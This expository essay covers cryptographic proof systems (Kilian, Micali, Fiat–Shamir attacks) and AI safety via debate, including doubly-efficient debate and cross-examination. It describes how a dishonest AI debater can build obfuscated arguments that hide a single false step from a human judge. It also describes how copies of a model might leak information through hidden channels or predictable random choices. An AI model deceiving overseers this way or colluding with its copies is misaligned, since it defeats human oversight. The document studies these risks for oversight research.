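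Interaction makes those sixty extra tests unnecessary. In Kilian's protocol the liar can prepare 2⁶⁰ roots in advance, but it has to send one of them before it learns which positions the verifier will choose. If it fails, the verifier knows and can refuse to continue. Ignoring collisions, a verifier who tolerates a thousand failed conversations still accepts a false claim with probability only about 2⁻⁷⁰.

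A CS proof does not record the failed attempts that came before it, so its reader has to assume an upper limit on t. For hashing, a designer can estimate that limit from the price of hardware and electricity, but it is much less clear what to count for an AI debater.

The factor t also appears in Micali's soundness proof. A liar that outputs a false CS proof must have queried the oracle about its root, because the oracle's answer determines the positions. If the liar makes t queries, then for some m, its mth query is the one about the root in at least 1/t of its successes. Micali reruns the liar from query m with fresh random answers, so that the root stays the same while the positions change, and reconstructs a PCP string from the openings, much as in the analysis of Kilian's protocol.

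Micali used k to set both the length of the hash and the error of the PCP test, which is 2⁻ᵏ. He proved that a liar making up to 2^(k/8) queries succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/16). His argument also requires the PCP string to be shorter than 2^(k/64) bits. For a string of 2⁴⁰ bits, k would have to exceed 2,560, about ten times the length of the hashes in the example. The theorem shows that CS proofs exist in the random oracle model, but it helps little in choosing a hash length.

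### How much a collision is worth

The later bound, with its term 4t²/2^λ, still assumes that a single collision lets the liar win. Whether this is too pessimistic depends on how the hash tree handles the bits of the PCP string. If the prover hashes each bit the same way regardless of its position, a liar who finds one collision between a hashed 0 and a hashed 1 can reuse it at every position and open the whole string however it likes. Chiesa and Yogev observe that the old bound is about right for this version.

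The designer can prevent this by including each hash's location in the tree in its input, so that a collision is useful in only one place. A single collision then lets the liar commit to two strings under the same root, which at most doubles its chance of success in that attempt. Fifty collisions could give it 2⁵⁰ strings, but the chance of finding that many is roughly the fiftieth power of the chance of finding one.

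The liar can also work backwards, which is subtler. It makes up many roots with no tree beneath them and asks the oracle which positions belong to each. It then writes a string that would pass the test for as many of these roots as possible, and varies the tree above the string, hoping to produce one of them. Matching a particular root takes about 2^λ hashes, but matching any one of t roots takes about 2^λ/t. After t hashes, the chance of a match is around t²/2^λ, as large as the collision term that Chiesa and Yogev hoped to remove.

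A hit is not enough, however, because the string must also pass the test for the root that the liar happened to hit. Chiesa and Yogev show that if the test is strict enough, a string of ℓ bits can typically suit only about ℓ of the t sets of positions, even when the liar writes it after seeing them all. The chance of success is therefore about ℓ/t times the chance of a hit. Combining this with the analysis of collisions, they obtain for a PCP written in bits:

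The probability of accepting a false claim is at most t · p + 12ℓ · t/2^λ, provided that λ is at least 2 log₂ t + 6.

A serious liar can compute many more hashes than the string has bits, so replacing 4t with 12ℓ is usually a large improvement. In the example, the second term falls from 2⁻¹³⁴ to about 2⁻¹⁵². The total stays at 2⁻²⁰ because the first term has not changed.

The new bound lets a designer use shorter hashes. For a PCP of 2³⁰ bits and an error of at most 2⁻¹²⁸ against 2¹²⁸ queries, Chiesa and Yogev show that the old bound requires 387-bit hashes, while the new one requires 291. With a slightly sharper version of their bound, the complete proof shrinks from 675 KB to 496 KB. They also describe attacks that nearly reach the new bound. For some PCPs whose verifier reads q positions, a liar succeeds with probability on the order of t · p + (ℓ/q²) · t/2^λ, so no better analysis can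 remove the factor t in front of p.

### Replacing the oracle with a real hash

No computer can store a random oracle, because even one with 256-bit inputs would need a table of 2²⁵⁶ independent random entries. Programmers instead use a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and assume that the guarantee still holds. Micali conjectured that suitable functions exist for CS proofs, but warned that replacing the oracle with a hash function does not always work.

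Unlike a random oracle, a real hash function has a short program. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi used this difference in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* to construct encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. Many cryptographers had believed that an attack on a scheme that was secure with a random oracle would have to use a specific flaw in the chosen hash function. The schemes were artificial. In *On the random-oracle methodology as applied to length-restricted signature schemes* (2003), the three call their earlier signature example "pathological" and note that it depended on signing messages of unlimited length.

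Also in 2003, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed an interactive argument that is sound but becomes unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transformation, no matter which efficient hash function replaces the verifier.

*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) uses a toy protocol to show how such attacks work. The prover picks a program C, an input x and an output y, and claims that C(x, w) = y for some witness w. The verifier receives a short digest of C at the start. The prover commits to w, the verifier replies with a random string ρ, and the prover then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C(x, w) = y or, under a strange extra rule, if C(x, w) is a 0 followed by ρ.

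This protocol is sound when run as a conversation, because a liar has to fix C and w before it sees ρ, so the output of C will match ρ only by luck. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, ρ is a hash of x and the commitment to w. The liar can now choose a program C that computes the commitment to w, hashes it together with x and outputs a 0 followed by the result. The liar then claims that C outputs a string y that begins with 1. The claim is false, since C's output begins with 0 for every witness, but the extra rule makes the verifier accept every time.

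Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample to the Fiat-Shamir transformation was an argument. *From Obfuscation to the Security of Fiat-Shamir for Proofs* (Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) distinguishes arguments, where the transformation can fail, from proofs with statistical soundness, and studies whether it can be secure for such proofs. In a three-message proof of a false claim, once the prover has sent its opening message, only a small fraction of the verifier's possible replies leave the prover any way to win. A good hash function only has to avoid those replies. In Kilian's protocol the fraction is not small, because almost every choice of positions has an answer with false certificates that would convince the verifier.

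Later attacks apply to protocols closer to the ones people use. Arnon and Yogev cite a 2019 result by James Bartusek and colleagues showing that the transformation can make arguments in the style of Kilian and Micali insecure. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked schemes based on GKR (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum), a popular protocol for checking large computations. Some blockchain networks rely on such schemes. Like the toy example, the attack involves a false claim about a program that computes the hash function used in the transformation.

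Experts disagree about how worrying this is. Arnon and Yogev call the GKR result "particularly alarming". Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), describes its setting as only "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" than those of earlier attacks, though he adds that the attack rules out any general proof of security for the transformation. The attack uses neither collisions nor large numbers of attempts, which are what the bounds above measure, so neither longer hashes nor stricter tests would stop it.

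One defence is to forbid programs that can compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, since hash functions are designed to be simple and these systems are meant to check large programs. They propose making ρ slower to compute. The prover hashes its opening message to obtain a puzzle, solves the puzzle, and then hashes the message and solution together to obtain ρ. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the program C is allowed to perform, so C can no longer compute ρ. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly.

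They prove that this repair works in a relativised model, in which the prover, the verifier and the program C can all query the same random oracle. The ordinary Fiat–Shamir transformation already fails in this model, because C can query the oracle for ρ and needs no code to compute it. The proof covers only three-message protocols and requires the original protocol to remain sound when C can query the oracle. It also can't rule out attacks that use the internal structure of a real hash function.

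### Which assumptions could be enough

Kilian's interactive protocol needs only collision resistance, and cryptographers would like to base a non-interactive version on a similar assumption. Collision resistance is falsifiable, meaning that an efficient referee could confirm an attack on it. The attacker hands over two inputs, and the referee hashes both and compares the results. The assumption that nobody can find a false CS proof is harder to test this way, because the referee would have to establish that the claim is false, which may take far more computation than the referee can perform.

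Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that this gap is difficult to close. They considered succinct non-interactive arguments for all of NP in which the liar can choose its false claim after seeing the public parameters, such as a hash key. If NP contains sufficiently hard problems, no reduction that uses the liar only as a black box can prove such an argument sound under a falsifiable assumption. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that, for some PCPs and sufficiently hard NP problems, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove Micali's CS proofs sound. The same holds for the Fiat–Shamir transformation of many well-studied interactive proofs and arguments.

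The difficulty is with rewinding. The reduction for Kilian's protocol can send a liar new coin tosses for the same root, and Micali's proof can do the same because it controls the oracle's answers. A fixed hash function always gives the same positions for a given root, so rerunning the liar from that root reveals the same few symbols every time.

These theorems rule out one type of security proof but do not provide an attack. A proof might still be possible if the reduction examines the liar's code or the designer accepts an assumption that is not falsifiable. Arnon and Yogev also list papers that prove the Fiat–Shamir transformation secure for specific protocols, using hash functions based on standard assumptions. They add that these methods have limited practical use and are often too slow, so nearly all deployed systems built on succinct non-interactive arguments still assume, without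 proof, that they remain secure when a real hash function replaces the random oracle.

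## Why limited computation can defeat the honest debater

An honest prover in Kilian's protocol has a lot of work to do, but none of it is hard. An honest debater sometimes has to find the error in an opponent's argument, which can be very hard. The 2018 theorem that debate can settle every question in PSPACE assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power for this search. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people instead, and found that a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

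### Debates about physics problems

The debaters, who knew a good deal of physics, stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. They argued about short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. One defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers. Many of the early ones were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong on a screening test.

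The debaters played to win, and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest strategy worked. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the project.

In free-form debates, the dishonest side could evade an objection or pretend that it concerned something else. Barnes and Christiano therefore made the debaters state separate claims, object to particular ones and continue with a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One used "the iceberg" to include the air bubble inside the ice in one part of the argument but not in another. If the debater is an AI, a copy of the system can be saved when it makes a statement and asked later what the statement meant. The copy was saved before the objection, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers it. In a debate between people, a teammate who has seen only the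 earlier part of the argument can answer instead.

Another rule deducted a small part of a debater's score each time they chose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can accept the deduction because exposing the mistake wins the points back, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. Barnes told Filan that the rule works because the debaters know which mistake is real, even though the judge does not.

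When faced with an obfuscated argument, the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which step is faulty, only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano had no debate rule that solved this problem.

### How to lose an error in a long argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a general strategy for the dishonest debater. She picks a claim related to the answer she wants to defend, one that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and that it implies her answer, and she supports each of these statements in the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that she may treat as true, from which she can easily derive a false answer.

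In their example from formal logic, Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can decide, and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her two claims is false, but nobody knows which.

If Bob challenges either claim, Alice splits it again. To defend a claim P, she picks another undecided statement B and makes these two claims:

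- B implies P.
- (B implies P) implies P.

If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. So however many times Alice splits a false P, the complete argument contains exactly one false claim at its lowest level. If each undecided statement is as likely to be true as false, twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million claims at that level, all equally likely to be the false one. The debate follows only one path down to a single claim, so Bob has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending at the false one.

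The physics debaters had to do this in ordinary language, with claims that sounded relevant. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. At the early branches of their examples, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by going through every claim.

### Why a suspicious style did not give the liar away

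Obfuscated arguments look the same to the judge as honest ones. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks an error is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who disagrees. Checking a few steps is unlikely to reveal the difference, because every step of an honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one.

Whether an argument reflects how someone reached the conclusion is a poor clue to whether it is obfuscated, because honest experts often rely on intuition and shortcuts, which they have to replace with a longer argument when they face a layperson. Length is a poor clue for the same reason. Barnes and Christiano show two honest physics arguments that each contain about thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out. Many of these claims could undermine the conclusion if even one of them were mistaken. To side with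 the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

An expert may still sense that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, which she didn't know, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and the judge is in that position in every debate.

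In the comments on *Debate update*, a reader proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The respondent called this the obvious next step but doubted it would work. The expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and debate is poorly suited to checking that kind of knowledge.

All this is weak evidence about how often the problem would arise. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can make obfuscated arguments. They had written a number of them, looked them over and concluded that a person could become good at it with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* nevertheless suggests that AI debaters might drift towards obfuscation in some settings, because it arose without anyone planning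 it.

### A number with two secret factors

Barnes and Christiano also give a cryptographic example in which it is clear how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 1,024-bit primes and publishes only the product N. In a debate over whether N is prime, Alice says it is and Bob correctly says it is not.

Both debaters can quickly find out that Bob is right. If a number N is prime and a is any whole number from 1 to N − 1, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, so a single a that gives a different remainder proves that N is not prime. For example, if N = 15 and a = 2, then 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, detects any composite (non-prime) number with high probability after a few random choices of a, but it does not reveal the factors.

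Finding the factors is a different matter. The difficulty of this problem also protected Vic from Peggy, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on it. Alice can therefore argue as follows:

1. Both secret primes are below 2¹⁰²⁴, so Alice only has to cover the numbers from 2 up to that limit. She claims that there is no factor of N in the lower half of this range and none in the upper half.
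2. Bob names a half that he says contains a factor.
3. Alice splits that half in two and again claims that neither part contains a factor.
4. After about 1,024 halvings, one number is left. The judge divides N by it and sees whether it is a factor.

Bob gets the first choice right, because a 1,024-bit number must lie in the upper half. After that he is guessing, and random choices would lead him to one of the two factors with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁰⁸. If he ends anywhere else, the judge finds Alice's last claim true, and she wins.

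A critic who could reliably beat Alice could also factor N. Anyone could run the critic's program, split the range themselves, let the program choose a half each time, and find a factor after about 1,024 choices.

Letting Bob present the primality test with a proof that it works doesn't solve the problem, because Alice can say that his proof contains a mistake she can't find, just as he said about her argument. If the judge rejects criticism that doesn't point to an error, Bob loses when he attacks Alice's intervals, and if the judge accepts such criticism, Bob loses when he defends his proof.

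Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a proof about primality tests would be much easier to find than a factor of N. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count in his favour. They worry about arguments, like those in the physics debates, where the honest debater can't show the judge this difference.

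### Who has to solve the hard problem

Only a liar has to solve the hard problem in Kilian's protocol, which is finding a collision. In the debate about N, the hard problem is finding a factor, and the honest critic has to solve it. The procedure for reading off a factor from the critic's choices is a reduction, like the one in Kilian's security proof, but it turns a successful honest debater into a factoring algorithm, so no such debater exists if factoring is hard.

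By comparison, Alice only has to repeat about a thousand times that there is no factor here. She doesn't have to know the factors, or even whether N is prime. The recipe for ordinary language works the same way, since it begins with an answer "that may or may not be true".

Increasing the security parameter also hurts the honest debater, whereas in Kilian's protocol it protects against cheating. A longer hash in that protocol makes a collision much harder to find and gives the honest prover only slightly more work. In the debate, Bob is the honest party, and a longer N makes his search much harder while Alice has only a few more halvings to announce.

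The judge can't fix this by asking Bob to be thorough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if neither debater knows which interval contains a factor, Bob has to check them all. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters would only have to work through one path in a huge argument. It loses this advantage if the critic has to search the whole argument before choosing the path.

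### Why an argument's verifier needs no critic

Kilian's verifier doesn't need a critic to point out an error, because a PCP spreads errors so widely that random spot checks will probably hit one. But an obfuscated argument may contain only one false step, which spot checks would probably miss.

Suppose an argument has about a million steps, and one is false. A judge who checks 240 steps at random has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of finding the false one. In the earlier example of Kilian's protocol, the verifier made the same number of checks on a string about a million times longer than this argument, yet almost never accepted a false claim.

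A PCP would also spread out the error in Alice's argument, but she would have to write out the whole argument first. She could never do this, because her argument about N covers about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. In the debate, she writes down only the claims on Bob's path, and the rest of her argument never has to exist. Recursive debate can therefore deal with arguments too large to write down, but this also allows a liar to defend an argument that nobody has seen in full.

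In some ordinary arguments, errors are spread out without any encoding. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a false statement. With twenty random picks, his chance of finding no false statement is less than 1%.

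If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single mistake can change the result. Bob then has a 2% chance of finding it if he checks one of the 50 at random, and he has to check all 50 to be certain. He faces the same difficulty as with the intervals, on a much smaller scale.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be enough to find a flaw. The argument must be either small or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They also conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have polynomial-length proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time using coin tosses. Most researchers believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE.

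An argument this short hardly needs the elaborate debate rules. Both debaters could write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgment could look for mistakes. Barnes and Christiano suspect that many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert may be rightly 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step.

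### Equal limits and unequal tasks

A debate can be unfair even if both sides have the same computing power. In practice, the debaters would probably be two copies of one model, so neither would be cleverer than the other. Barnes told Filan that this was part of what first drew her to debate. She thought that if people couldn't favour the truth even slightly when the two sides were evenly matched, the outlook was poor in any case.

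But two debaters with equal budgets can still have tasks of very different difficulty. In the debate about N, Alice only has to calculate the midpoints of her intervals, while Bob has to factor a 2,048-bit number. Doubling both budgets helps neither of them, because Alice doesn't need the extra computation and Bob still doesn't have enough. In the example from logic, Bob could use a doubled budget to check twice as many claims, but Alice would only need one more round of splitting to restore the odds.

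Stricter limits on Alice wouldn't help the judge either, unless they kept her from making any argument at all. The judge depends on the honest critic to find the flaw, and limiting the liar doesn't ensure that the critic can find it.

A liar with more computing power than the critic might know exactly where the flaw is, for instance because she chose the two primes herself. This hardly matters if Bob alone picks the intervals, since he will almost certainly miss the factors anyway. But if debaters can accept a penalty to choose the next claim, she could lead the debate away from the error. Barnes and Christiano's version picks a debater at random when both are willing to accept the penalty, so she would make the choice about half the time. She could also use arguments whose flaws she can find but Bob can't. If the debaters were equal, the judge could at least hope that each knew whatever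 the other knew.

Giving the critic more computation is more promising, but how well it works depends on the question. A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances that researchers can identify. A liar has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be difficult in other cases.

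One reply concerns tasks such as finding the best option of some kind. A critic with more time can often find a better option than Alice's, so the judge can see whether the answer depends on which side gets more resources. In factoring, Bob has no partial progress to show the judge before he finds a factor, so a moderate increase in computation does not help him. According to the reply, researchers would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with extra structure that a debate protocol can exploit.

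## Doubly-efficient debate: a cheap honest side against an unlimited liar

In the debate about N, Alice could defend a false claim because she never had to write down her whole argument. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires her to write it all down. An honest opponent can then find an error with a manageable amount of computation, and unlimited computing power doesn't help the liar.

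### What the definition demands

The debate is about a program M and an input x. M may be a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as the plan for reviewing studies on caffeine, and some of its T steps may be questions to the human-judgment oracle. Alice claims that M outputs 1 ("yes") on x, and Bob claims that it outputs 0. A debate protocol gives each of them an honest strategy and tells the judge how to decide. It must meet two conditions:

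- Completeness: if M outputs 1, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if M outputs 0, Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most s, whatever she does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. "Whatever" includes strategies that take unlimited time, while the honest strategies must run in polynomial time. The judge's time may grow only linearly with the length of the input and of a single oracle question. Ideally, the number of questions the judge asks people stays constant.

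Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used the term "doubly-efficient" for interactive proofs in which a single prover runs a polynomial-time computation and a client checks the result much faster. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted the idea to two provers and human judgment.

Kilian's verifier needs no help against a lying prover, but the judge in a debate is protected from a lying Alice only if Bob plays well, which is why the soundness condition mentions him. Training is supposed to ensure that he does. For every input, the rules define a zero-sum game in which the side with the right answer has a computationally efficient strategy that wins more often than it loses. This is a reason to expect training to reward honesty, although *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* cautions that it doesn't guarantee that the trained system will behave as intended. After training, no person judges the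 debates, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, so an incompetent Bob would leave the user unprotected.

### One written computation, one disputed step

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes a transcript of M's run on x, with the result of every step. Where M asks for human judgment, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
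2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it. If the step is a question to the oracle, a person answers it. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If M outputs 1 and Alice is honest, every step in her transcript is correct, so even an unlimited Bob has no error to point to. If M outputs 0, Alice's transcript must end in 1 while the true one ends in 0. Bob runs M himself, compares the two transcripts, and points the judge to the first difference. All the earlier entries are correct, so the judge sees a step with correct inputs and a wrong result.

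Alice can't avoid this by computing for longer, because only one transcript for x has every step right, and it ends in 0. In Kilian's protocol, by contrast, false certificates exist but are too hard to find. The honest side in this debate always wins, so c is 1 and s is 0.

Each debater runs M once, which takes about T log T steps, including keeping track of positions in memory. For a program with a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to name a step, and a person answers at most one question.

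Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted laws containing a few key phrases that gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that trusting a law drafted by a language model would normally require expert lawyers to check all of it. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent would challenge the drafting model, and a person would judge only the passage they disagreed about.

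The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by fixing the method, M, in advance. In the debate about whether N is prime, Alice chose to argue about intervals. If M is the Miller–Rabin test, with its random choices fixed beforehand, intervals never come up and Bob wins easily. If M is a search through all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible factors, the transcript is too long for either side to write.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for a judge who reads the whole debate. The debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as in the 2018 game. But M now runs in polynomial time, so an honest debater can find the memory states by running M. The judge reads about log T states of S bits each. The best known protocol with a single prover takes time that grows with S², and it doesn't work when M can consult an arbitrary black box.

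### When people give different answers

Human judges often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the model to an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. M's output is then also random, and it equals 1 with probability above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false.

Alice can no longer write down the one correct answer to a question, so she states the probability of a "yes". The debaters then have to draw an answer with that probability. If either debater drew it alone, they could pick whichever answer suited them, so each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. For example, if Alice has stated a probability of 0.75 and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, which leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and the other doesn't depend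 on it.

Bob can stop the debate at any step and claim that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people the question. In the caffeine review, Alice might leave out a study because she predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the share of people who see one is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last answer drawn decides who wins.

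Alice could still misstate every probability by too little for anyone to notice. How much this helps her depends on the program. Suppose M collects answers to 1,000 questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is "yes". If people always say "yes", it always outputs 1, but if the probability of each "yes" falls to 99.9%, it outputs 1 only 37% of the time.

The theorem therefore assumes that M is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most δ, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by less than Kδ. K is about 1,000 for the program above, but about 1 for a program that picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and returns the answer.

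The proof treats Alice's small lies as a run of M with a slightly different oracle. That oracle's probabilities differ from the real ones by less than 1/d, where d is 150K rounded up, so the small lies together change the final probability by less than 1/150. After allowing for sampling errors, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Playing the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1%.

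The judge needs on the order of K² human answers, however long the program is, but the constants are large. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects 192 · d² · ln 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million for K = 1. For K = 1,000 it would be 20 trillion, although running the program itself involves only 1,000 questions. The theorem saves human effort on long programs only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and advise anyone unsure about the constants to trust that version.

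### Claims that come with a solution

People can often check a proposed solution but have no program for finding one. For example, the researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning, without supplying a plan for the caffeine review. Alice then writes the plan and justifies each part. The plan and its justification are the witness w, and M is the instruction to check the justification and then carry out the plan.

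The debate proceeds as before, with both x and w as inputs to M. Bob doesn't need a witness of his own, because if the claim is false, M rejects any witness Alice proposes, or probably rejects it if people's answers vary. Bob only has to run M on the witness she chose. Like Peggy in the 1988 protocol, the honest prover has enough computing power to argue from the witness but not to find it.

Apart from constant factors, the costs are as follows:

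| Setting | Each honest debater | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from everyone, judge reads the whole debate | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Same answer from everyone, judge reads selected entries | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Varying answers, judge reads selected entries | K² · T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Here l is the length of an oracle question. When the judge reads selected entries, the debate requires the same resources with or without a witness.

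### What the stronger guarantee costs

None of these theorems assumes that factoring, finding collisions or any other problem is hard. They would hold even if P equaled NP, and they hold for any black box in the role of human judgment. Doubly-efficient debate needs an honest opponent who can run all of M, instead of the assumption an argument system makes about what the liar can't compute.

Someone also has to write the transcript in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning has no such transcript. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations. The extended Church–Turing thesis, which is unproved, holds that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis is right, a human-checkable version exists, but it may be far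 too long. For example, a quadratic slowdown would turn a million steps into a trillion.

A model may also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while a justification of the same answer that humans could check would be roughly as long as that data. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing this out in full, but it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

An honest Alice must also predict human answers extremely well. If the transcript contains 10,000 predictions, each correct with probability 99.99%, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%, and an opponent with enough time will find any mistake and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how much AI systems know about human judgment, and they leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough. The version with probabilities tolerates small errors at every step,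 as long as none of them is large.

The theorems also take human answers as correct by definition. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, M gives the wrong result and the debate confirms it. This problem is worse when Alice supplies the witness, because she can look for a plan whose weak points are all ones that people misjudge. Slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, list such biases as an open problem, along with obfuscated arguments.

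### Holding a debater to its earlier answers

A judge who reads only a few entries of the transcript needs to know that Alice can't change them after hearing Bob's objection. Storing the whole transcript where she can't alter it ensures this, however much computing power she has. Two other methods work without storing all her answers.

One option is for Alice to send the root of a hash tree, as in Kilian's protocol. The judge keeps this 256-bit root, and Alice later opens the entries that matter. The root binds her only as long as she can't find collisions, so the debate would have computational rather than statistical soundness. An honest Alice also saves no work, since she has to compute every entry before she can hash it.

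The other method is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020 and which involves questioning an earlier copy of the debater. With language models, the operator can run a second copy or remove the later messages from the model's input. More computing power doesn't help the copy, because it has no information about which claim has come under attack.

This resembles the rewinding in the security proof for Kilian's protocol. A real verifier can't rewind a prover that runs on someone else's computer, but whoever runs an AI debate can rewind the debaters because they control both.

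The two methods also bind a debater to different things. A hash fixes the bits of a text but not their meaning. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" in two senses, and a hash of her statements would not have stopped her, because she changed the meaning without changing a word. A copy of her can be asked which sense she intended, and it can also answer questions that nobody had thought of when the debate began. It works like an enormous table of answers to every possible question, except that nobody has to write it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination therefore extends debate between unlimited debaters to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose evidence is exponentially long.

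Cross-examination fails if the copy learns what it isn't supposed to know, either through a hidden channel between copies or from the question itself. If Bob asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble, a clever copy may guess why he is asking. Such a leak doesn't weaken a hash tree, because a limited liar who knows which entry is in dispute still can't open it to a second value.

The judge could also mistake an honest debater for a liar, because two copies of the same honest model may answer a vague question differently. An honest prover opening a hash tree avoids this risk because it always gives the same answer.

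The coin-flipping step also uses cross-examination. Each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy, so neither can choose a number in response to the other's. But if both debaters are copies of one model, and that model tends to pick certain "random" numbers, Bob may be able to guess Alice's number and choose his own accordingly. The Lean version avoids this by taking random numbers from outside the debate.

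Hashing can also bind competing provers without any copies. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum let a weak client give the same program to several servers and get the right result if at least one is honest. If two servers disagree, the client searches for the step where their runs diverge, as van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain in *VerSum*. Each server sends a hash-tree root of its memory halfway through the run. If the roots match, the client looks in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It repeats this until one disputed step remains, which it checks itself. The client never reads a whole memory state, but a server that could find hash collisions might cheat. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol with statistical soundness for a narrower class of computations.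 *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the hash-based approach to training neural networks. Honest servers must then agree to the last bit, but different chips may add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work for Gensyn, wrote software that fixes the order. They put the total overhead at less than tenfold, compared with at least 10,000-fold for cryptographic proofs, but the client accepts a false result if every server lies.

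*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores whether cross-examination could also expose obfuscated arguments. In the debate about N, Bob could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she confidently gives a wrong one. This works only if Alice can't tell his problem from a real one.

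Bob can plant a solution in some problems but not in others. If the task is to find an input with a given hash value, he can choose the input first and hash it, which gives him a problem whose solution he knows. He has no such shortcut if the task is to find an input that, hashed together with a given text, produces a value with many zeros at the start.

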